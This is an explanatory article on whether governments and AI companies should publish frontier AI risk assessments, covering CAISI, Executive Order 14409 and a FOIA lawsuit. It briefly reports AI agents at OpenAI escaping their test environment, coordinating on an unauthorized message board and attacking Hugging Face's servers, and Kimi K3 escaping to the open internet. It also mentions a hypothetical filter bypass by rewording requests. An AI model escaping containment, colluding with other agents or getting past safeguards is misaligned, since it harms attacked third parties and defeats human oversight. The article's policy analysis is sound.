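# Publishing or withholding government and company assessments of frontier AI risk

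## What an AI risk assessment contains and who can read it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, and a few government laboratories, test them for abilities that could do severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They use the results to write a risk assessment, and someone has to decide who may read it. The assessment covers how likely and how severe the harms from a model are, and the evidence for those judgments.

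People who argue for publication usually start by saying that those who bear a risk have some claim to know about it. They add that outsiders can check a company or an agency against its promises only if they can see what it found, and that a hospital cannot prepare for a kind of attack that nobody has told it about. People who argue for withholding say first that some true statements about a model would help a person misuse it. They also fear that public panic could do more damage than the danger itself, and that a rival company or state that reads an assessment would learn how far ahead or behind it is.

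### The documents

A system card, also called a model card, is the report a company publishes with a new model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two are versions of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. System cards can contain mistakes. Two days after releasing an earlier pair of models in June, Anthropic added a changelog to those models' *System Card* (2026) with corrections to mislabelled charts and to the description of one result.

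A system card is based on a safety framework, the company's published rules for which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers four dangers: AI that helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, AI that replaces the rare experts needed to make new kinds, AI that sabotages the institutions relying on it, and AI that automates research. Hacking is not on the list, though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, found that it was the biggest reason for changes in the company's latest risk report.

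A risk report gives a company's judgment of the total risk from its models, including those used only internally, and the reasoning behind that judgment. Anthropic published its first in February 2026 and has promised one every three to six months, on a schedule separate from model releases. Each report is supposed to set out the threat models (step-by-step accounts of who could cause a particular harm and how), the test results, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. The August 2026 report was 186 pages long, and in it Anthropic rated all four dangers "low" or lower.

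Governments also write evaluations. On July 17, 2026, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), released its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it was released. Six days later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute released a joint study of another Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.

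Other government tests are classified. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for benchmarking the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA director decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for sharing them with the public.

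Expert syntheses are among the most open risk assessments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which anyone can read, summarizes the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote it with over 100 other experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the text. A synthesis can only use evidence that its writers can obtain and cite, so it will tend to lack whatever the other documents leave out.

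### One assessment in seven parts

It is more useful to consider the parts of an assessment separately than to ask whether to publish or withhold the whole document. Suppose a government laboratory has tested an invented model, Heron, for its cyber and biological abilities. Everything in the middle column below is made up.

| Part | In the Heron assessment | Who could use it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
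| Overall conclusion | Heron greatly helps a competent criminal hacker. It gives a beginner little help towards a biological weapon. | Legislators and customers, to decide whether to regulate or buy. Rivals, to see where they stand. Criminals, to choose a tool. |
| Threat models | A gang uses Heron to enter hospital networks and demand ransom. A small group with undergraduate biology tries to obtain a known pathogen. | Hospitals and DNA suppliers, to guard the likely routes. Other testers, to spot a route left out. An attacker short of ideas. |
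| Test scores | Heron completes 46 of 100 staged break-ins. Its predecessor completed 20. | Researchers and insurers, to follow the trend. Rivals and investors, to compare products. |
| Test methods | The tasks, time limits, tools and number of attempts, and whether the filters were on. | Scientists, to repeat the test or find fault with it. A developer, to train a model to pass. |
| Specific dangerous findings | A flaw, still unrepaired, that Heron found in widely used mail software. A laboratory problem it solved better than specialists. | The software's maintainers, to repair it. Health agencies, to tighten controls. Attackers, immediately. |
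| Weaknesses of safeguards | One way of rewording a request gets past Heron's filters in 3 tries out of 10. | The developer, and others with similar filters, to fix them. Anyone who wants the forbidden answers. |
| Uncertainty or dissent | Two of the nine testers think the biological conclusion too confident, because volunteers in the trial gave up early. | Officials, to decide how much weight the conclusion can bear. Critics and company lawyers, to attack it. |

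An attacker can act directly on two of these parts, the dangerous findings and the weaknesses of the safeguards. Few people urgently need them: the maintainers of the mail software, Heron's developer, and perhaps a dozen officials. Far more people can use the overall conclusion and the dissent, from which a criminal learns little except that Heron may be worth trying. Parts in between, such as the threat model, are harder to decide on, because the description that shows a hospital which route to guard could also help an attacker use that route.

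CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 is a fair example of how a publisher can share findings without sharing dangerous details. It published its conclusion and the scores, but withheld the questions it used to test the model's safeguards. On ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI described the set-up in detail, including the processors it rented. It also reported weaknesses in the safeguards: GLM-5.2 never refused on ten of the attack-building tasks, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI described its 30 malicious cyber requests only by type of activity, and the biology set in two sentences, so readers learn that the safeguards are weak in biology without getting a list of questions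 that get past them.

Besides safety, another reason to keep test questions private is that a developer can train a model on public ones, by accident or otherwise, which makes its score much less meaningful. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) compares CAISI's results with those of DeepSeek, the model's Chinese developer. DeepSeek's figures put the model level with American ones about two months old. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests beforehand and included some non-public ones, found it level with a model about eight months old. Part of that gap may come from DeepSeek's choice of tests rather than from leaked questions. Keeping a method secret can make a score more trustworthy, but it also makes the score harder for outsiders to check.

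### From full publication to silence

The laboratory that holds the Heron assessment could publish all seven parts, a summary (most likely the conclusion and a few scores), or the full document with passages removed. It could give the full document in confidence to a regulator, or to an external reviewer who gives a public opinion on it. It could also wait to publish until the mail software is repaired, or say nothing.

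A redacted text lets readers see where material was removed, which a summary may not do even if it contains the same facts. The contents page of Anthropic's first risk report lists "Appendix redacted" on page 100. People outside the company don't know what the appendix contains, but they can ask about it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring of its own AI systems from the August report to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models.

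How much a company can redact before a report is no longer an assessment is a matter of judgment. Anthropic counts a report as "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. If such a report also covers a model capable enough to automate AI research, the company must bring in at least one external reviewer. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text in every case.

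For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, used a version of Anthropic's February report that included five passages the public cannot read. METR also asked the company more than two dozen questions and tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. Anthropic did not request a similar review of its August report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, may request an outside review but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

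Delay suits the parts of an assessment whose danger wears off. In August Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had been off for contractors' conversations with its models, 133 million of them by the count in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap had lasted nearly a year and had closed in April, so the news was no longer of much use to anyone hoping to exploit it. (The timing was not necessarily a choice, since the company had failed to notice the gap for months.)

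Withholding the existence of an assessment goes further than withholding its findings, because nobody then knows there is anything to ask for. Anthropic says in its policy that it will disclose the existence of each redaction and try to give a brief reason for it. Executive Order 14409 contains no comparable duty to announce that a test took place. A company that wanted to keep a model secret would also have to keep its assessment secret. The August risk report, for example, revealed that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

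An institution can also withhold the rules it uses to make its assessments, as with the American threshold for covered frontier models. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model, and that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom of information law and sued for it. The government responded with 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

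Government testing does not generally require secret rules. In November 2026 the same Commerce Department centre released draft testing practices for public comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system, and SI stands for superintelligence. The centre could follow these practices exactly and still keep its findings secret.

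Public rules are useful even when the findings are withheld, because outsiders can see the rules change. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, which is a higher threshold. The Next Web could report the change because the company's rules are public. Newspapers couldn't make the same comparison if the NSA raised its threshold, because that threshold isn't public.

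### The Seoul commitment

On May 21, 2024, 16 companies from the US, China, the Middle East and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. More had joined by February 2025. The seventh commitment is to be publicly transparent about how the company carries out the other six, which include assessing the risks of its models (ETO AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Even then, signatories are to give more detail to "trusted actors" such as governments.

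The exception can be read in two ways. If the words about proportion apply to both halves, a company should publish slightly risky information when the public gains a lot from it. If they apply only to commercial information, a company can withhold anything that increases risk at all. Anthropic took the second reading, or something close to it, in its 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It removed text that would "directly increase misuse-related risk" without weighing the benefits of publishing it, and applied a balancing test only to commercial secrets. Under that reading, the Heron laboratory could remove both its threat models and the flaw in the mail software, since both might help an attacker a little. Under the first reading, it would have to consider how much the hospitals needed them. The commitments are voluntary, and each company decides for itself when the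 exception applies.

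## How governments came to publish, and then withhold, their tests of AI models

In June 2026, according to press reports, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. CAISI had only ever published a small share of its tests, and it continued to publish some after the instruction, so the public lost less information than it might seem. Officials also wrote new rules that summer for how the government reviews American models before release, and they have withheld those rules too.

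### CAISI's public evaluations

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and that September it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found DeepSeek's models significantly weaker and less cost-effective, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In November it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, made by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in May 2026.

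CAISI's own count of completed evaluations had by then passed 40. That number has caused some confusion. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) gives it as the number of evaluations CAISI had published, and calls them "a shared public baseline". But most entries on NIST's list of the centre's publications are guidance, research on testing methods, or announcements of agreements, such as one to help the government evaluate AI systems before buying them. If we count the three evaluations of Chinese models and a joint pre-release test with UK AISI from the Safety Institute period, the public had seen perhaps one in ten of the 40 when the halt came. (The exact share depends on whether the 40 includes tests from before the change of name.)

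Companies that gave CAISI their models had not agreed to publication. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with NIST gave it access to major new models before and after release, but had no provision for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In early May 2026 the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the two older agreements were continuing on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department removed its description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

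Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had also withheld a complete report on an earlier red-teaming exercise, in which testers tried to make AI systems misbehave.

### Executive Order 14409

The June 2 order came after a postponement. The Federal Register printed its text three days later, and CAISI does not appear in it. Agencies had 60 days to set up the classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release.

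The benchmarking process covers only hacking ability, so a model's usefulness for making a biological weapon does not affect whether it becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and others from the Defense Department. The NSA director does not have to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, although Commerce was consulted on the design of the process through the head of NIST.

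Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under nondisclosure and security rules, and can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days run up to the developer's planned release of the model to other trusted partners. That may be earlier than the public release, which news stories often give as the end of the 30 days. A previous draft reportedly gave the government 90 days.

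The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. Companies can therefore decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme could miss important models if major developers decline, or if the criteria for a covered model are too narrow. It also warns that confidential sharing could make federal systems a target, because they would hold sensitive details about models and cyber threats.

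On June 12, ten days after the order, the government restricted two models by other means. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit over the framework, states that officials had never before used the legal authority behind the directive to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 was at first available again only to partners that government agencies had picked, and neither the partners' names nor the selection criteria are public. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30.

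### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on June 9, citing unnamed sources. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

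There is little evidence about the reasons for the instruction. The Journal wrote that it came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a plausible reason to withhold some findings, but the account comes from unnamed sources and describes the mood in which officials acted more than an argument they made. In the only official comment on the record, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that carrying out the president's AI agenda is "a whole-of-government effort", which does not address publication.

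The Journal's sources also described a dispute over who should do the testing. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the newspaper called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

Members of Congress from both parties asked about the halt. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that this helps American developers compete. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick for the specific justification for blocking the reports and set a deadline of September 1.

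### What CAISI published after the halt

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, a month after the reported instruction, and published all 21 pages on July 17. CAISI and UK AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model. Moonshot planned to make the model's weights public by July 27.

The two institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws, it never ran an attacker's code on the target, the most severe outcome. The best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The simulated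 network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results apply more to small, weakly defended companies than to well-guarded ones.

To make a fair comparison, the testers ran the American models with their safeguards switched off. The assessment therefore contains government measurements of what leading American models can do at full strength in a cyberattack, published six weeks after officials had reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing. (It also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, against 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment six days before. The gap is small, but readers can see it only because both documents are public.)

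CAISI published a third assessment on September 17, of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CAISI published three evaluations in the roughly eight months before the halt and three in the three months after it.

All six cover open-weight Chinese models. This record would fit a ban on reports about American models, about closed models, or about anything a company shares in confidence before release. The White House has not said publicly which of these rules, if any, CAISI follows.

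CAISI's reports on Chinese models became narrower. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna's letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), cites reports that the latest evaluations no longer include such findings. The omission is hard to explain as a precaution against hackers or weapons makers, though Khanna was asking for the reason and did not report one.

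The centre has also kept publishing general guidance. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take serious actions without being told to. The last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly. The centre's November draft on measuring uplift is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

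### GOLD EAGLE

The executive order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House announced on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm the ones that companies and agencies report, and decide which to repair first. In the Heron example, the unrepaired flaw in the mail software would go to GOLD EAGLE. A body like this could get a dangerous finding to the people who need it without publishing it or telling attackers.

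But the public knows little about how GOLD EAGLE operates. The White House said in its press release that the programme had already begun taking in reports of flaws from across industries, but according to Protect Democracy it did not name any participating company, terms or legal authority. The programme appears to depend on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. When Protect Democracy sued on September 1, that protection was due to lapse at the end of the month, though the Senate had voted to extend it to December 11. A senior official had said at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

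CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was also using the GOLD EAGLE programme to decide which organizations get access to frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* adds that the government must now approve the partner lists for the companies' early-access programmes, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House says that participation is voluntary.

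### The framework and the lawsuit

A White House official said that the review framework was complete by the August 1 deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen its details. On August 4 the White House discussed it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) calls the text discussed there a draft, so it may have changed since.

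The White House planned to show its AI framework only to companies that take part in the reviews, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Smaller developers, researchers and allied governments would have to guess what it contains.

The order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. An unnamed official acknowledged this to reporters on August 3, and added that it "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official gave no reason for withholding the text. Forlini could not determine whether the administration was worried about national security, did not want comments from outside experts, or had some other motive.

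Some of the contents leaked within days. Axios' *Scoop*, citing people briefed at the meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the government's 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees can use it, and logs record who does. Officials from several agencies review the model. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to those planned for release.

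The framework excludes open models and expressly places no restriction on them after release. If this account is right, it would not cover the models tested in CAISI's six published evaluations of Chinese AI, so the public results and the secret rules would concern separate sets of models.

Protect Democracy tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On August 7 it sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework, the terms for taking part, the names of participants and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmarks or threshold. The case is therefore about whether the government can keep its procedures secret, and a win for Protect Democracy would not by itself make any test results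 public.

Protect Democracy also asked the agencies to hurry, because developers were releasing new models every few weeks and the rules might be out of date by the time an ordinary request succeeded. Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days. The science office asked the group to send the request another way, and the other two had not answered when the group sued.

The science office then produced the 132 pages mentioned earlier. According to Marcus, who had copies, officials had greyed out nearly everything except the fact that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. In mid-September, Protect Democracy's lead counsel said she expected an agreement very soon on a schedule for further documents, and the two sides reached an agreement that month. But around the beginning of November, The Information's *Trump Administration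 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office had since sent a letter declining to produce key documents about the framework.

### CAISI's leadership and independence

CAISI went through these months with hardly any stable leadership. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as director. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head since. (Khanna's letter describes Fall as having resigned in one place and as having been ousted in another, so it is poor evidence on which of the two happened.)

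According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in September to coordinate federal AI policy, after ordering the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Because of that order, CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

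On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The article, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), attributes this to two former officials who did not want to be named. Critics told the reporter that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said the president had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers.

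The centre published an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September and guidance in October, so the Associated Press overstated the case when it also wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". But secrecy does make the worry about interference harder to settle. If the White House had softened a finding about an American model, people outside the government would have no earlier version to compare it with.

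### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI publishes some of its test results and names at least the open-weight models. In one set of results, it compared the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It chose them because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released. AISI gave the models short tasks that test particular skills at four levels of difficulty, and longer attacks on simulated networks. It also announced that it would test Kimi K3 the same way once the weights were public.

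The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is less specific about American models. Its written findings give averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and mention that four closed models completed the simulated attack, but do not name the four. Readers can tell from the text alone how far Kimi K3 is behind the leaders, but not which company's model would be the most dangerous in a criminal's hands.

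An institute can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release. UK AISI has usually had that cooperation, though this seemed to change in September 2026. On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give the new models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, the Office of the National Cyber Director.

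Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that UK AISI would not get access to the models, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Politico instead describes a delay, with American testers getting access first and foreign partners later. Even a delay would prevent UK AISI from finishing its tests before the models' public release. A senior US official told Politico that the developers are American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company had answered Kelly's request for confirmation when the article was published.

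## The case for publishing

People who want the American government to publish its AI tests and rules often give several reasons in the same letter or court filing. These reasons rest on different premises and justify publishing different parts of an assessment. For example, someone who wants hospitals to be ready for an attack needs the threat models, while someone who suspects officials of favouring one company needs the rules and the list of participants, and may not need the test scores.

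### Legitimacy

A company that releases a frontier model exposes people to a risk they did not choose. The company, or the government, has decided that the benefits are worth it. Anyone who accepts a risk on other people's behalf owes them reasons they can examine and reject. On this argument, the company or government should publish its reasons even if the decision was good and publishing them makes no one safer.

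Protect Democracy argues in its lawsuit that without seeing the rules, the public cannot judge whether officials act for the public good or out of favouritism and undue influence. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but says that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and should not have Americans' "blind trust".

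The idea that justice requires openness is much older. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that there can be no justice without publicness. By his test, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the person doing it could not openly declare the general rule behind it. A large state that plans to annex a small neighbour, for example, cannot say so, because the small states would unite against it. A laboratory, by contrast, can announce that it keeps attack instructions secret until the software is repaired, and the policy will work just as well. An official who held back results that embarrass the president's friends could not announce that rule and keep following it.

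Kant's test still allows some secrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of police who plan a raid on the mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the raid, but that does not make the raid unjust, and the police can publicly defend the general rule that they may arrive without warning.

A more serious problem is that powerful people can announce almost any rule and still carry it out. Kant himself thought that a ruler with irresistible power could safely publish a harsh rule. The White House official who told reporters that the administration would not "broadcast" its framework did not undermine that plan by disclosing it. The plan therefore passes if the test is only whether officials can declare a rule and still carry it out. It does much worse if the test is whether reasonable people would accept the rule, which seems closer to what Kant meant.

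The legitimacy argument does not require anyone to publish everything. Few airline passengers have read an aircraft's safety file, but they can find out what standards it had to meet. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) makes the comparison with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits. For each, the government uses some mix of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review. By that standard, the Heron laboratory would have to publish its conclusion and its reasons, but could keep the flaw in the mail software secret.

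### Accountability

Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, was more interested in how officials behave when people are watching. In *On Publicity*, part of a 1791 essay on how parliaments should conduct their business, he called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy". He answered the complaint that publicity shows distrust of officials by saying that good institutions are built on distrust, because people with great power have great temptations to abuse it. He also mocked officials who tell the public that it is too ignorant to judge and then keep it ignorant.

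Bentham's argument assumes that officials and companies will sometimes act carelessly or in their own interest, and that the prospect of exposure restrains them. He allowed exceptions, including one for information that would help an enemy. That exception easily covers an unrepaired flaw in mail software, but not a list of the companies taking part in a government programme, at least without an explanation of how an enemy could use the list.

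Protect Democracy applies the same reasoning to the review framework. Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, courts cannot review a decision they do not know about, and a company that officials exclude cannot find out why. The group asks only for the rules, so the government cannot answer it simply by citing the danger of publishing test results.

The group also has reasons for urgency besides the pace of new models. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed with the lawsuit, argues that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, and that investors were making commitments they could not reverse.

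*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left and right that wants the framework published, and notes that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, asks whether people harmed by a model can still hold the company liable if it made a false safety claim and the government approved the model anyway. If they can't, a secret approval could protect the company more than the public.

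In his letter, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) says that the missing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship leave a critical gap "for the U.S. government". This argument is weak as stated, because officials can read results that CAISI does not publish. But Khanna also asks whether CAISI will test future Chinese models for propaganda at all, so he evidently could not tell whether it had stopped running the tests or had only stopped publishing the results. Khanna is the senior Democrat on the responsible committee, so if he could not tell, few voters could.

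### Error correction

Testers make some mistakes that they are unlikely to notice, because they share assumptions with their colleagues and may have reasons to prefer one answer. Outsiders, who have different assumptions and interests, can find these mistakes only if they can see what the testers did. This is a reason to publish methods and scores as well as conclusions.

Senator Ted Budd (2026) argues for publishing on the grounds that leading AI companies already work with outside researchers to look for weaknesses in their models, and that open findings help later researchers build on the work. He adds that CAISI's published tests exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models, so that American businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese products. His request is mild, since he also praises the NSA's expertise and supports a role for the agency. His point about Chinese models has become less urgent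 since June, because CAISI has kept publishing assessments of them. His point about research still applies to the American models, because CAISI has not published their test results in its own reports.

Protect Democracy's example is from July 2026, when AI models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Protect Democracy points out that the people now working on this problem cannot know whether the government's review tests for it.

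The example shows that outsiders can produce a detailed account of a failure within weeks. It is less clear that publication made this possible, because OpenAI had invited both groups to investigate. They needed the freedom to publish their conclusions and access to the evidence, since an outsider could not have counted the agents from OpenAI's 37 pages alone.

Kimi K3 is a better example of what outside testers can do. According to Khanna's letter, the model escaped a test environment during outside testing in August and reached the open internet. Outsiders could run that test without an invitation because Kimi K3's weights are public. When the government withholds its results on a closed American model, the public has to rely mostly on tests by the company and by outsiders the company has given access.

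Outside checks also matter more when there is reason to doubt the insiders. CISA is one of the three agencies in charge of the classified tests, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes it as "in tatters". The administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* criticizes CAISI's voluntary agreements with AI companies. It proposes a research body independent of the industry that would also study harms outside national security, such as damage to privacy. Publishing CAISI's methods would let others see whether its dependence had affected its work, though it would not make CAISI independent.

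### Preparedness

Hospitals, banks and utilities, rather than governments and AI companies, run most of the systems that an attacker would target, and they can prepare only for dangers they know about. If a new model makes it easy to break into a hospital network, the hospital needs to know that, and roughly how an attack would proceed, early enough to strengthen its defenses.

Officials can warn some of these organizations privately. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of banks about the risks of an Anthropic model, according to a Reuters report cited in a letter from the Office of Representative Latta. That works for a few large banks whose chief executives can be briefed together. But the United States has about 6,000 hospitals, and a warning sent to all of them would not stay private for long. Hickok expects that under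 the executive order, many cybersecurity professionals at companies running critical infrastructure will not know how the models scored.

This argument supports publishing the overall conclusion and at least an outline of the threat models, but gives little support to publishing participants' names or the government's legal reasoning. Unlike the legitimacy argument, it also depends on the prediction that people who receive a warning will act on it.

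### When a secret can be legitimate

All four arguments allow some secrets, so their supporters need a way to tell acceptable secrets from unacceptable ones. The political theorist Dennis Thompson offers one in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), which addresses the problem that some policies a democracy has chosen would fail if officials carried them out in public. He argues that a secret can be legitimate if the decision to allow secrets of that kind was made in public. Citizens then know that such secrets exist and have had a chance to argue about whether they should, even though they do not know what the secrets are.

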